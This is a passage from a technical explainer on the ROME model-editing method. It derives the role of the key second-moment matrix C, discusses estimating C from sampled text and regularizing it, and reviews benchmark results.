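In these units the disturbance tr(ΔCΔᵀ) is just the sum of the squared entries of Δ̃. The problem is to find the matrix with the smallest entries, in this sense, that maps k̃* to r. The answer is the plain correction

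Δ̃ = r k̃*ᵀ / ‖k̃*‖²,

and converting back by multiplying on the right with C^(−1/2) gives the ROME formula. The divisor s turns out to be the squared length of the whitened key. So the identity version of the edit isn't wrong in itself. It is the best edit for keys that use all directions equally, and ROME applies it after making the keys do so.

In the example, C^(−1/2) is the diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 1. It turns the stored keys into (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the edited key into (0.5, 1), whose squared length is 1.25. The plain correction for the transformed key has the row (0.4, 0.8), whose squared length, 0.80, equals the disturbance. Multiplying the row's entries by 0.5 and 1 gives the earlier row (0.2, 0.8).

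The identity version also depends on the scale of each key entry, which is arbitrary. Suppose we halve the first entry of every key and double the first column of W to compensate. The layer's outputs stay the same. The ROME edit still has the same effect on every output, but the identity edit does not.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues used whitening to get one row vector from several keys, a case the single-key formula doesn't cover. Users of their image editor could point to several places where a change should apply, such as the heads of four horses, and each place supplied its own key. Bau and colleagues whitened these keys, found the direction in which the whitened keys were jointly largest, and multiplied that direction by C^(−1/2). With only one key, this reduces to C⁻¹k*.

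### The change at any other key

Multiplying Δ by an arbitrary key k gives the effect of the edit on that key's output:

Δk = r · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / s.

The fraction is a single number, so the edit adds some multiple of the same vector r to every output in the layer. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write this number as p(k*, k) and point out that it is the dot product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. It equals 1 when k is k*, but it can exceed 1 because it grows in proportion to the length of k. In the example, the key (0, 2) has p = 1.6, so its output moves 1.6 times as far as the edited key's. Swapping the two keys can also change the number. Editing (1, 1) changes the output for (0, 1) by 0.8r, while editing (0, 1) would change the output for (1, 1) by the full residual of that edit.

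The ROME edit leaves a key's output unchanged only if the key is orthogonal to k* after whitening, which is different from being orthogonal before it. The key (1, −1) is orthogonal to k* = (1, 1) before whitening, so the identity edit doesn't change its output, but the ROME edit changes it by −0.6r. The ROME edit doesn't change the output for (4, −1), but the identity edit changes it by 1.5r.

The main limitation of the method is that it minimizes the total disturbance across the stored keys without limiting the change for any single key. The ROME edit moves the output for (0, 1) by 0.8, while the identity edit moves it by only 0.5. The ROME edit still has the smaller total disturbance because it moves the output for (2, 0) by 0.4 instead of 1.

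The update may give little protection to the facts one would most like to preserve. Meng and colleagues compute C from every token of the text they sample, not just from subject names, so a landmark mentioned once or twice in the sample has almost no weight in C. If that landmark's key resembles k* in a direction that is rare among keys from other text, the edit can change the landmark's output a great deal while adding very little to the total error that the update minimizes.

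Hu and colleagues computed p for pairs of facts in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, among others. In every layer they examined, the distribution of p had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, which suggests that most pairs of facts barely affect each other but a few affect each other strongly. Larger models had values closer to zero.

A large p is sometimes desirable, as when an edit should carry over to another language. Verma and colleagues edited facts in English and measured p at the key for the same subject in other languages. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, p averaged 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. About a fifth of the change reached the German key, and almost none reached the Hindi and Urdu keys.

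They then trained the model to represent the same subject more similarly across languages, which raised p to 0.858 for German and 0.618 for Hindi, but the edits did not transfer consistently better. German efficacy fell from 72.6% to 61.2%, and Hindi efficacy stayed at about 50%. They attribute this to the other languages needing a change in a different direction. The part of the German residual at right angles to the English one was still 0.86 times as long as the English residual, and no choice of C can supply that part, because an edit only adds multiples of r. The efficacy figures deserve some caution, since ROME succeeded on only 50.8% of the English CounterFact edits in this setup. This doesn't affect the measurements of p, which depend only on the keys and C.

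### Comparing C with the identity in trained models

The algebra guarantees a smaller disturbance for the keys that went into C, but whether this noticeably affects a model's predictions has to be tested. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared the same edit with and without C in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and keys of 3,072 numbers. With the identity in place of C⁻¹, the edit still raised the target token to fifth place among the model's predictions, but it also promoted that token about seventy times as far everywhere else as the edit with C⁻¹ did. This is one figure from one small model, but the effect is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

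*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) makes the case against C. A reworded prompt produces a slightly different key, k* + δ, and there the edit changes the output by

r · (1 + k*ᵀC⁻¹δ / s)

instead of by r. If δ lies in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses, dividing by a small eigenvalue magnifies it, and the edit overshoots or falls short. In the example, a rewording that shifts the key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5) gets 0.6r from the ROME edit and 0.75r from the identity edit. The paper, which studies edits to the same subject, reports a deviation of about 26.1 with C and 17.4 with the identity. Its update writes the new pairs only approximately, but the argument applies equally to ROME.

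This result is compatible with Oskin's, which concerns leakage to unrelated text rather than consistency between near-copies of the edited key. C can also improve consistency across rewordings. If the key shifts to (0.5, 1) instead, the ROME edit delivers 0.9r and the identity edit again delivers 0.75r. The effect of C therefore depends on the direction in which the keys of rewordings differ. To balance both goals, an editor could minimize a weighted sum of the two errors. The solution has the same form as before, with C replaced by C plus a multiple of E[δδᵀ], the second-moment matrix of the differences between rewordings.

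### Sums, averages and random keys

Multiplying C by a positive constant c has no effect on the update. C⁻¹k* and s are both divided by c, so the constant cancels in the fraction. In the example, the average over the two stored keys is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5. C⁻¹k* is then (0.5, 2), s is 2.5, and the row vector is still (0.2, 0.8). An average over a sample of text can therefore replace a sum over everything the layer has stored, without knowing the number of stored keys. The cancellation depends on the constraint being exact. The scale of C matters in MEMIT, which balances C against an approximate memorization term.

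When C is the average E[kkᵀ], the mean squared change per token is ‖r‖²/s. The average of kᵀC⁻¹k over the keys used to compute C is the trace of C⁻¹C, which equals the number of entries in a key. In GPT-2 XL that number is 6,400, so if an edited key has this average value of s, the root-mean-square change at a random token is ‖r‖/80, or about 1.3% of the change at the edited key. A subject's key may have a value of s well above or below the average, and a small root-mean-square change still allows large changes at a few tokens.

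Lemma D.1 of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* derives ROME's row vector by minimizing a variance over random keys. The edit adds r times a random number to each output, and for ROME that number has mean zero and variance 1/s. We can therefore also think of an edit as adding noise to every unrelated token, and of ROME as the edit that adds the least noise.

*Moir* (2026) connects C to the model's predictions as well as the layer's outputs. K-FAC, a standard approximation in optimization, estimates how much a small change Δ to one weight matrix alters a network's predictions. Up to a constant, its estimate is tr(GΔCΔᵀ), where C is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs and G is that of the gradients at its outputs. *Moir* proves that G cancels out of the solution when the edit must satisfy an exact constraint, just as the weighting matrix M did in the previous section. On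 this reading, ROME minimizes K-FAC's estimate of the change in the model's predictions. However, the estimate treats keys and gradients as statistically independent, which amounts to assuming the same M for every token.

### Why C is not a covariance matrix

Papers on model editing often call C the covariance of the keys, but a covariance matrix describes variation around the mean. If μ is the average key and Σ the covariance matrix, then

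E[kkᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ.

The second-moment matrix equals the covariance matrix only when the average key is zero, as Bau and colleagues note. This is why Meng and colleagues call it an "uncentered covariance". The average key in a transformer need not be zero, so the choice of matrix can affect the edit.

Using the covariance Σ in place of the second-moment matrix C would minimize the variation in the changes and ignore their average. The mean squared change at a random token is tr(ΔCΔᵀ), while tr(ΔΣΔᵀ) is smaller by ‖Δμ‖², the squared length of the average change. For an edit that added the same vector to every output in the layer, tr(ΔΣΔᵀ) would be zero.

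In the example, the average key is (1, 0.5), and the covariance matrix has rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.25). This matrix has no inverse, but the edit that minimizes tr(ΔΣΔᵀ) still exists, with row vector (1/3, 2/3). It moves the outputs for (2, 0) and (0, 1) by the same amount, two thirds of r, so the variation is zero. However, the total disturbance is 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the ROME edit. Lemma D.1 avoids this problem by assuming a mean of zero, which makes the variance equal to the mean squared change.

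Subtracting the mean makes more sense if the edit may also change the layer's bias vector, since the bias can absorb a constant shift. One can derive this update by appending an entry fixed at 1 to every key, treating the bias as an extra column of W, and applying the ROME formula to the longer keys. The part of the row vector that belongs to the original entries then becomes a multiple of Σ⁻¹(k* − μ), so the mean is removed from the edited key as well as the matrix. The benefit is probably small in a large model, since the average value of s rises only from 6,400 to 6,401 in GPT-2 XL, and ROME does not change the bias.

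## How is the second-moment matrix estimated, and how much text does it need?

The vectors k* and r in the ROME formula come from the edit, but C has to be estimated from a sample of text. Collecting the sample is the slowest part of the method and can take hours, while an edit takes about two seconds. However, the same estimate of C can be reused for every later edit to that layer, and experiments with smaller samples suggest that a few minutes of computation are usually enough.

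### From Wikipedia articles to a matrix

Meng and colleagues estimate C in four steps:

1. They draw articles at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 May 2020, without taking any article twice.
2. They run each article through the unedited model, from its first word up to the longest text that the model can process at once (1,024 tokens for GPT-2 XL).
3. At the layer they want to edit, they record the key at every token in float32, a number format that takes four bytes per entry.
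4. They compute the second-moment matrix of the recorded keys and save it for later edits.

A program can estimate the second-moment matrix without storing the keys. *Running stats objects for pytorch*, by ROME co-author David Bau, is a small library for computing statistics over large datasets. Its SecondMoment class holds only a running sum and a count. For each batch of keys, it adds the products kkᵀ to the sum and the number of keys to the count, and at the end it divides the sum by the count. The library can save the result to a file, so other programs can use it without running the model again.

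For GPT-2 XL, keys have 6,400 numbers, so C has 6,400² entries and takes about 164 megabytes in float32, regardless of the amount of text. Storing 44 million keys separately would take about 1.1 terabytes. The size of C grows with the square of the key length, so for GPT-J, whose keys have 16,384 numbers, it takes about 1.07 gigabytes.

Every key has the same weight in the average, so a long article has more influence than a short one. But the sample includes only the first 1,024 tokens of each article, so it overrepresents their openings.

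In EasyEdit's version of the ROME code, *compute u* loads the saved matrix, inverts it and keeps the inverse in memory. Each later edit to that layer needs only one multiplication of the inverse by a new k*.

### 100,000 keys or 44 million?

According to ROME's appendix, sampling stops after 100,000 key vectors. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* reports that MEMIT, which uses the same kind of matrix, takes about 44 million keys for each edited layer, or 440 times as many.

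The 100,000 figure is most likely the number of articles. *compute u* passes the setting "mom2_n_samples" to the function that gathers the statistics, where it becomes "sample_size". In davidbau's library, "sample_size" is the number of items to take from a dataset, while SecondMoment counts every key it receives. If each item is one article, 100,000 articles averaging 440 tokens produce 44 million keys. That average is plausible because many Wikipedia articles are short and the context limit cuts off the long ones.

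This explanation assumes that ROME's statistics function uses the library in this way. The method names support this assumption, because the EasyEdit code reads the finished matrix through a method called "moment", and the SecondMoment method that returns the average has the same name.

Running times independently suggest that the usual sample size of 100,000 is not a count of tokens. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) also gives this size for MEMIT and a later method called AlphaEdit, and reports that computing the statistics for Llama3-8B-Instruct took about 56 hours on one NVIDIA A100 processor. If the sample had contained only 100,000 tokens, each would have taken about two seconds. Judging by the times in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, a single NVIDIA A6000 processes roughly 1,500 tokens per second with the similarly sized Llama-2-7B.

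The difference matters for planning the computation, but probably not for the quality of the edits. At 440 tokens each, about 230 articles would supply 100,000 keys. That is nearly 16 times the key length of GPT-2 XL and 6 times that of GPT-J, and the experiments described below found little loss with samples this large relative to the key length.

### Running times

*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* reports that processing the full sample of 44 million tokens on a single 48 GB A6000 takes about 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL, 6 hours for GPT-J and 8 hours for Llama-2-7B. ROME edits one layer, so this is also how long it takes before the first ROME edit can be made. MEMIT edits several layers, which brings the total to 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 hours for Llama-2-7B. The 56 hours that Eskandar and colleagues report are also for methods that edit several layers, so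 they aren't comparable with the single-layer times. The computation has to be repeated for every new model, which Eskandar and colleagues give as one reason for designing a method that uses only the weights.

Running the model takes most of the time. Computing kkᵀ for one GPT-2 XL key takes about 41 million multiplications, while a forward pass through the whole model takes about 1.5 billion per token.

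The computation could take less time even with the full sample. The total times for GPT-J and Llama-2-7B are six and five times the time for one layer, respectively, which suggests that the program runs the text through the model again for each layer. One forward pass computes the keys of every layer, so a program could update all the matrices in the same pass. The running sums for six layers of GPT-J would require about 6.4 gigabytes. For a ROME edit to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, the program could also stop each forward pass at that layer.

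### How many keys does an inverse need?

C has an inverse only if the sample contains as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries. GPT-2 XL needs 6,400 such keys, Llama-2-7B needs 11,008 and GPT-J needs 16,384.

*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* gives the minimum as one less than the key length. This is correct for a single MEMIT edit, because the matrix MEMIT inverts also includes the new key's product k*k*ᵀ, which can supply the last independent direction. ROME inverts C alone, so its minimum is the key length itself.

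A small change would give ROME the lower bound as well. Suppose we replace C in the formula with C + k*k*ᵀ. The edit must change the output for k* by exactly r, so counting k* among the preserved keys adds the constant ‖r‖² to the disturbance, whichever edit we choose. The best edit stays the same. In the algebra,

(C + k*k*ᵀ)⁻¹k* = C⁻¹k* / (1 + s),

and the factor 1 + s cancels when we rescale the row vector to have inner product 1 with k*. The drawback is that the program can no longer reuse one inverse for every edit.

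Having enough keys doesn't guarantee that they are independent. If two articles begin with the same token, that token has the same key in both, because nothing precedes it. More often, keys are only nearly dependent. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* found that samples of the minimum size sometimes produced matrices that couldn't be inverted, especially for Llama-2-7B. Larger samples usually avoid this. Eskandar and colleagues note that in practice the matrix may have full rank, in which case ordinary text uses every direction at least a little.

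### Editing with a small sample

*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* repeated a set of edits with different numbers of sampled keys to find out how many an editor needs in practice. It used EMMET, which applies the ROME formula when it writes one fact at a time. For this case, the experiment covered 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of one. The edits were spread over several layers, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of ROME's usual single-layer edits.

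The table gives the summary score for each sample size, with the neighborhood score in parentheses.

| Keys in the sample | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × key length | 49.9 (49.1) | 50.5 (50.0) | 50.3 (50.2) |
| 2 × key length | 82.6 (63.6) | 87.7 (71.8) | 74.4 (49.5) |
| 3 × key length | 83.3 (64.9) | 89.2 (75.2) | 76.3 (52.0) |
| 4 × key length | 83.3 (65.0) | 89.0 (74.7) | 77.7 (54.4) |
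| 10 × key length | 83.9 (66.6) | 89.5 (76.6) | 79.3 (56.7) |
| About 44 million | 83.6 (65.6) | 89.7 (77.6) | 80.8 (59.0) |

When the sample size equals the key length, all three models score about 50. This is worse than an edit with no effect, which would have left GPT-2 XL with its original scores of about 22 on efficacy and 78 on neighborhood. Its efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores were all between 49 and 51. The edits apparently damaged the model so badly that which of the two objects it gave the higher probability was close to random.

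Doubling the sample removes most of the problem. For GPT-2 XL, 12,800 tokens, or only about 29 articles at 440 tokens each, do almost as well as 44 million. When the number of tokens is ten times the key length, GPT-2 XL scores 0.3 points higher than with the full sample, but this difference is too small to mean much.

A small sample makes the edit less specific. When the sample is at least twice the key length, efficacy is above 99% in every case and paraphrase scores are about as high as with the full sample, so the edit still works on its own prompt and on rewordings. However, it also spreads further to similar subjects. At twice the key length, GPT-J's neighborhood score is nearly six points lower than with the full sample, although its paraphrase score is higher (97.4 compared with 95.0).

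Llama-2-7B needs more text than the other two models. The paper describes its performance at twice the key length as within 95% of the full-sample result, but for single edits the table gives only 92%. The neighborhood score at that size is 49.5, so the original object is the more probable one on only about half of the neighboring prompts. The summary score only partly reflects this weakness because efficacy and paraphrase are both near 100. Single edits pass 95% at four times the key length.

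The paper recommends ten times the key length as a general rule, or 64,000 tokens for GPT-2 XL, about 110,000 for Llama-2-7B and about 164,000 for GPT-J. Each is less than 0.4% of the usual number. At the speeds given above, collecting them would take less than a minute and a half per layer for each model. When the number of tokens is only twice the key length, batches of 1,024 edits lose somewhat more than single edits, and their scores fall from 81.4 to 78.7 on GPT-2 XL and from 87.8 to 85.5 on GPT-J.

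These results support using a much smaller sample for CounterFact edits, but the experiment did not test long series of successive edits or how well the edited model performs on other tasks. Performance on other tasks matters because C is meant to protect the layer's outputs on text in general, and the neighborhood score covers only prompts about subjects that resemble the edited one. A matrix estimated from 29 encyclopedia articles might score well on those prompts and still give poor protection to computer code or to languages that the articles don't contain.

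### Why the minimum fails and twice the minimum works

The collapse at the minimum sample size is a case of overfitting. The ROME formula gives the vector b that minimizes the average of (bᵀk)² over the sampled keys, subject to bᵀk* = 1. In GPT-2 XL, b has 6,400 entries and the constraint determines one combination of them, which leaves 6,399 free. With only 6,400 sampled keys, these free entries can cancel the edit's effect on almost every key in the sample, but there is no reason to expect the same on other text.

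Regression theory lets us put numbers on this. If we whiten the keys and rotate them so that k* lies along the first axis, the constraint fixes the first entry of b, and choosing the others becomes an ordinary least-squares regression with d − 1 coefficients, where d is the key length. Let n be the number of sampled keys, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The expected disturbance on new text is then

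(n − 1) / (n − d)

times the disturbance that the true C would give. On the sample itself, the expected disturbance is only (n − d + 1)/n times that value.

When the number of sampled keys n is twice the key length d, the disturbance on new text is about twice the minimum, but on the sample it appears to be about half the minimum. The factor for new text falls to about 1.5 at n = 3d and 1.11 at n = 10d. For GPT-2 XL with 44 million keys, it is 1.0001. At n = d, the denominator is zero, so the expected disturbance is infinite.

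These figures roughly fit the experiment. Doubling the mean squared change multiplies its square root by about 1.4. If an edit with the true C changes the output at a typical unrelated token by 1.3% of the length of r, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-2 XL, an edit with C estimated from 12,800 keys changes it by about 1.8%. It isn't surprising that such a small increase hardly affects the scores.

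These assumptions are optimistic, though, because consecutive tokens in an article share a topic and a style, so 12,800 tokens contain less information than 12,800 independent keys. The formula also predicts the same factor for every model at a given multiple of the key length, but at twice the key length Llama-2-7B loses 9.5 points of neighborhood score and GPT-2 XL loses only 2. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* suggests that Llama-2-7B's sampled keys are highly correlated, which would help explain the difference.

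The eigenvalues of C give another view of the same failure. When a sample has barely enough keys, its matrix usually has at least one eigenvalue close to zero. Call the corresponding eigenvector u. Dividing by the tiny eigenvalue makes u dominate C⁻¹k*, and once we rescale to satisfy the constraint, the row vector is approximately

uᵀ / (uᵀk*).

The edit's effect on a token then depends almost entirely on the component of the token's key along u. The sampled keys happen to have very little of this component, but keys from other text may have as much of it as k* does. The effect on an arbitrary token is therefore about as large as r, in either direction. This happens at nearly every token of every prompt, including the other tokens of the edit's own prompt, so even the efficacy score falls to chance, although the formula still returns v* for k*.

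Suppose that ordinary text produces the keys (2, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, with slight variations, but a sample of two happens to contain (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1). The sample matrix then has diagonal entries 8 and 0.02 and zeros elsewhere. If the edited key is (1, 0.1), the formula gives the row vector (0.2, 8). The edit changes the output for the edited key by r, as required, because 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, but it also changes the output for (0, 1) by 8r.

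With the correct matrix, whose diagonal entries are 4 and 1, the row vector would be about (0.96, 0.38), and the change at (0, 1) would be 0.38r. The total disturbance over (2, 0) and (0, 1) is 64.2‖r‖² for the sample-based edit and 3.85‖r‖² for the correct one. On the two sampled keys, however, the sample-based edit has the lower total, 1.6‖r‖² against 7.4‖r‖², so the editor could not detect the problem from the sample alone.

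### Adding a multiple of the identity

A standard remedy is to replace C with C + εI, where ε is a small positive number. This is called Tikhonov regularization, or ridge regression in statistics. It adds ε to every eigenvalue, which barely changes those much larger than ε but raises those near zero to about ε. This prevents a direction from dominating the update merely because the sample missed it.

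The edit remains exact as long as the same matrix appears in the divisor:

Δ = r((C + εI)⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ(C + εI)⁻¹k*).

This Δ minimizes the disturbance on the sample plus ε times the sum of the squared entries of Δ. It approaches the ordinary ROME edit as ε goes to zero, and the version with the identity in place of C as ε grows. The inverse of C + εI doesn't depend on the edit, so a program can still compute it once and reuse it.

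In the example, setting ε = 1 raises the diagonal entries of the sample matrix from 8 and 0.02 to 9 and 1.02. The row vector becomes about (0.92, 0.81), and the change at (0, 1) falls from 8r to 0.81r. The total disturbance over (2, 0) and (0, 1) falls from 64.2 to 4.04 times ‖r‖², close to the minimum of 3.85.

Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the plain ROME update, but it changes the effect of a fixed ε. An ε that is negligible next to a sum over 44 million keys might be substantial next to their average. One sensible way to choose ε is to compute the average of (bᵀk)² over keys from a second sample of text for several values of ε, and keep the value that gives the smallest average. This tests, without editing the model, how well the edit would preserve outputs.

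Regularization also helps with large samples. Float32 carries about seven significant digits, so eigenvalues smaller than roughly a ten-millionth of the largest are mostly rounding error, and inverting them magnifies that error. Higher precision also reduces the problem. The documentation by davidbau advises converting the data to double precision before adding it to the statistics when higher precision matters, and *compute u* has a precision setting.

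Some editors add a multiple of the identity, but its effect on its own is hard to judge from published results. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* adds 10⁻⁵ times the identity to its estimate of C. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* adds a small regularization term to MEMIT's matrix for Llama-2-7B, because the matrix had no inverse when the sample was small and the batch had fewer than ten edits.

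The term made the matrix invertible, but it apparently didn't make up for the missing text. For single MEMIT edits on Llama-2-7B, the summary score was 53.4 with a sample equal to the key length and 65.0 with twice that. With ten times the key length, it was 83.8, higher than the 79.0 for the full sample.

MEMIT's matrix is k*k*ᵀ plus a positive multiple of C, so in exact arithmetic it is invertible whenever C is. Where MEMIT's matrix was singular, C must have been singular too, so the ROME formula's scores of about 50 on Llama-2-7B may come from an inverse that was mostly rounding error. An ε just large enough for the inversion to succeed is generally much smaller than the ε that minimizes the disturbance on new text.

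### Which text should the sample contain?

Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text, and later work on GPT-style models has largely done the same. Wikipedia is convenient, but neither interpretation of C in the derivation clearly favors it. If C represents the keys that the layer received during training, the sample should resemble the training data, but OpenAI removed Wikipedia articles from GPT-2's training data. If C represents the outputs worth preserving, the sample should resemble the text that the edited model will process in use.

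*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* directly tests the second idea on masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text using the visible tokens on both sides. Such a model starts with the whole answer hidden and reveals it gradually. In use, it therefore mostly processes text with gaps, which a sample of complete text doesn't represent.

The researchers took 100,000 passages of up to 256 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They made two copies of each passage and hid a random 15% to 75% of the tokens in each copy. They then ran the model on these copies and recorded keys only at the visible tokens, since edits also use keys from visible tokens. This gave about 5 million keys per layer.

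They then made the same CounterFact edits to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, using three versions of C: the identity, an estimate from complete text, and an estimate from masked text. Everything else stayed the same, including the ROME update at layer 7.

| Measure | Identity | C from complete text | C from masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the edit's own prompt | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.1 |
| Paraphrase | 59.6 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
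| Neighborhood | 70.9 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| Unrelated prompts with the same top prediction | 83.4 | 88.0 | 89.9 |

Estimating C from masked text rather than complete text added 2.6 points of paraphrase transfer and nearly 2 points on unrelated prompts. Using C at all added more, 5.8 and 4.6 points respectively. Whether C harms paraphrases is disputed, but in this model it helped them while reducing the edit's effect on unrelated prompts. However, this study averaged each edited key over many partly hidden versions of the statement, which may make the keys less sensitive to rewording than an ordinary ROME key.

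This comparison used only one diffusion model and one benchmark, so the size of the gain may differ for GPT-style models. The reasoning still applies to them, though, so the statistics should come from inputs like those the model will receive, such as conversations in the usual format for a chat assistant or code for a coding model. Changing the text adds no work if the editor has to compute C anyway, and with a sample of ten times the key length, comparing several choices would be quick.

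An editor can also combine texts by adding their second-moment matrices. A weighted sum of one matrix from Wikipedia and another from code equals the matrix from a mixed sample with those weights. The editor could also add a heavily weighted kkᵀ, where k is the key for a subject that the edit must not disturb.

An edit that protects some keys more usually protects others less. In the earlier example with old keys (2, 0) and (0, 1), an edit to (1, 1) changed the two outputs by 0.4r and 0.8r. If we count (0, 1) ten times, the diagonal entries of C become 4 and 10 and the row vector becomes about (0.71, 0.29). The change at (0, 1) falls to 0.29r, but the change at (2, 0) rises to 1.43r.

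## What does the formula guarantee, and what have tests of it found?

The ROME formula guarantees that the edited matrix returns v* for the key k*, up to rounding error, and that no other matrix that does so causes a smaller total disturbance over the keys used to compute C. Both guarantees hold for any W, any invertible C and any nonzero k*, whether v* is a vector of random numbers or one that makes the model answer "Paris".

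How the edited model behaves is a separate question, because the algebra does not guarantee that

- a real prompt produces k*,
- any particular existing fact survives, or
- later layers turn v* into the new answer.

Most published tests measure behavior, which depends on all of these. A few experiments change only C⁻¹. They suggest that C⁻¹ makes edits more specific, although the benefit varies greatly with what they measure.

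### What the algebra leaves open

The key k* is an average over texts with different random prefixes, so it might not be produced exactly by any one text. Call the individual keys k₁, …, k_N. The edit changes the output for kⱼ by pⱼr, where pⱼ = k*ᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / s. Since k* is the average of these keys, the pⱼ average exactly 1 and the edited outputs average exactly v*, but individual outputs can differ from v*. Suppose C has the diagonal entries 4 and 1, as in the earlier example, and k* = (1, 1) is the average of (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5). The edit then changes the two outputs by 0.6r and 1.4r. The formula gives no guarantee for prompts outside the N texts.

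For a single existing key k, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives only a loose limit:

‖Δk‖ ≤ ‖r‖ √(kᵀC⁻¹k / s).

If k is as long as k* after whitening, this allows a change as large as the full residual. The change reaches that size when another subject has exactly the same key as the edited one. No edit to W could give these two subjects different outputs, because a matrix returns only one output for each key.

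The value v* comes from a numerical search, which can fail. In EasyEdit's code, `compute_v` takes at most a fixed number of gradient steps, stops early if the loss falls below 0.05, and caps the length of the change at a set multiple of the original output's length. If the search ends with a vector that doesn't produce "Paris", the formula still writes it.

Even after a successful search, the model may answer other questions about the tower incorrectly, because the search tries the new value only on the edit's own prompt, with various prefixes, and on "Space Needle is a". Meng and colleagues note that the edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. They also warn that a successfully edited model will still guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence.

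### ROME's results on CounterFact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME one edit at a time, on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J. According to the README of the official code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, every editing method must return the original values of the weights it changed, which lets the evaluation program undo each edit before making the next.

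The table compares ROME with two forms of fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one layer by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. The constrained version also limits how much any single weight can change.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
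| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Both forms of fine-tuning teach the model the new answer. With plain fine-tuning, the new answer carries over to rewordings but also spreads to neighboring subjects. On GPT-J, the original object remains more likely than the new one on only about a tenth of the neighboring prompts. Constrained fine-tuning mostly leaves neighboring subjects unchanged but fails on about half of the rewordings. ROME does well on both, though its neighborhood score falls by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J. These drops are larger than the margins of error, which are about 0.7 and 1.2 points, so the edits do change some facts they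 should leave alone.

ROME's edits also pass the lenient efficacy test by a wide margin. On GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeds the original's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit's own prompt and 62.7 points on rewordings of it.

ROME also outperformed methods that don't resemble fine-tuning. MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, scored 99.1 on efficacy with GPT-2 XL but only 37.9 on neighborhood. Knowledge Neurons hardly changed the answers and scored 28.7 on efficacy. ROME's lead was less clear on zsRE. Its efficacy was 99.8, but two weight-predicting networks trained on zsRE data did better on rewordings. Every method's specificity was within about a point of the unedited model's 24.2.

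Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, across 50 facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate the ROME text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic fluency score was almost the same for both methods (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning), so it apparently did not capture some loss of fluency that readers noticed.

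These results depend on the choice of layer and token, the averaging that produces k*, the search for v*, and the formula. Fine-tuning differs from ROME in nearly all of these, so we can't attribute a gap between their scores to any one of them. Efficacy mainly tests v*, since the formula makes the edited matrix map k* to v* by construction. C⁻¹ ought to improve the neighborhood score, but that score also depends on how much the keys of similar subjects overlap in the chosen layer. Testing the formula alone would require a second set of ROME edits with the same k* and v* but a different row vector, which the 2022 comparison doesn't include.

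Meng and colleagues tried every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL and found that edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with the best generalization at layer 18. They took this as support for their earlier finding that the middle layers recall facts. Later work cited by Oskin gives reason to doubt this reading. Hase and colleagues found that the measured causal effect of a location explains less than one percent of the variation in editing success, while the choice of layer alone explains 94%. Good editing scores at a layer are therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

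### Edits without C⁻¹

One setting in the ROME code's *compute u* turns off the multiplication by C⁻¹, which makes C⁻¹ easy to test on its own. Without C⁻¹, the edit still returns v* for its key, so any difference must come from how the edit affects other keys.

Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on LLaMA-2-7B in *Navigating the Dual Facets*. They edited 100 facts from zsRE into the model one after another and measured the effect on its general abilities. ROME did better with C than without it on all the benchmarks in the comparison. The version without C deteriorated most noticeably on TyDiQA (questions in many languages), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and MBPP (short programming tasks). The advantage of C began to fade after about 20 edits. They show these results only in a chart, so it's hard to give the size of the difference.

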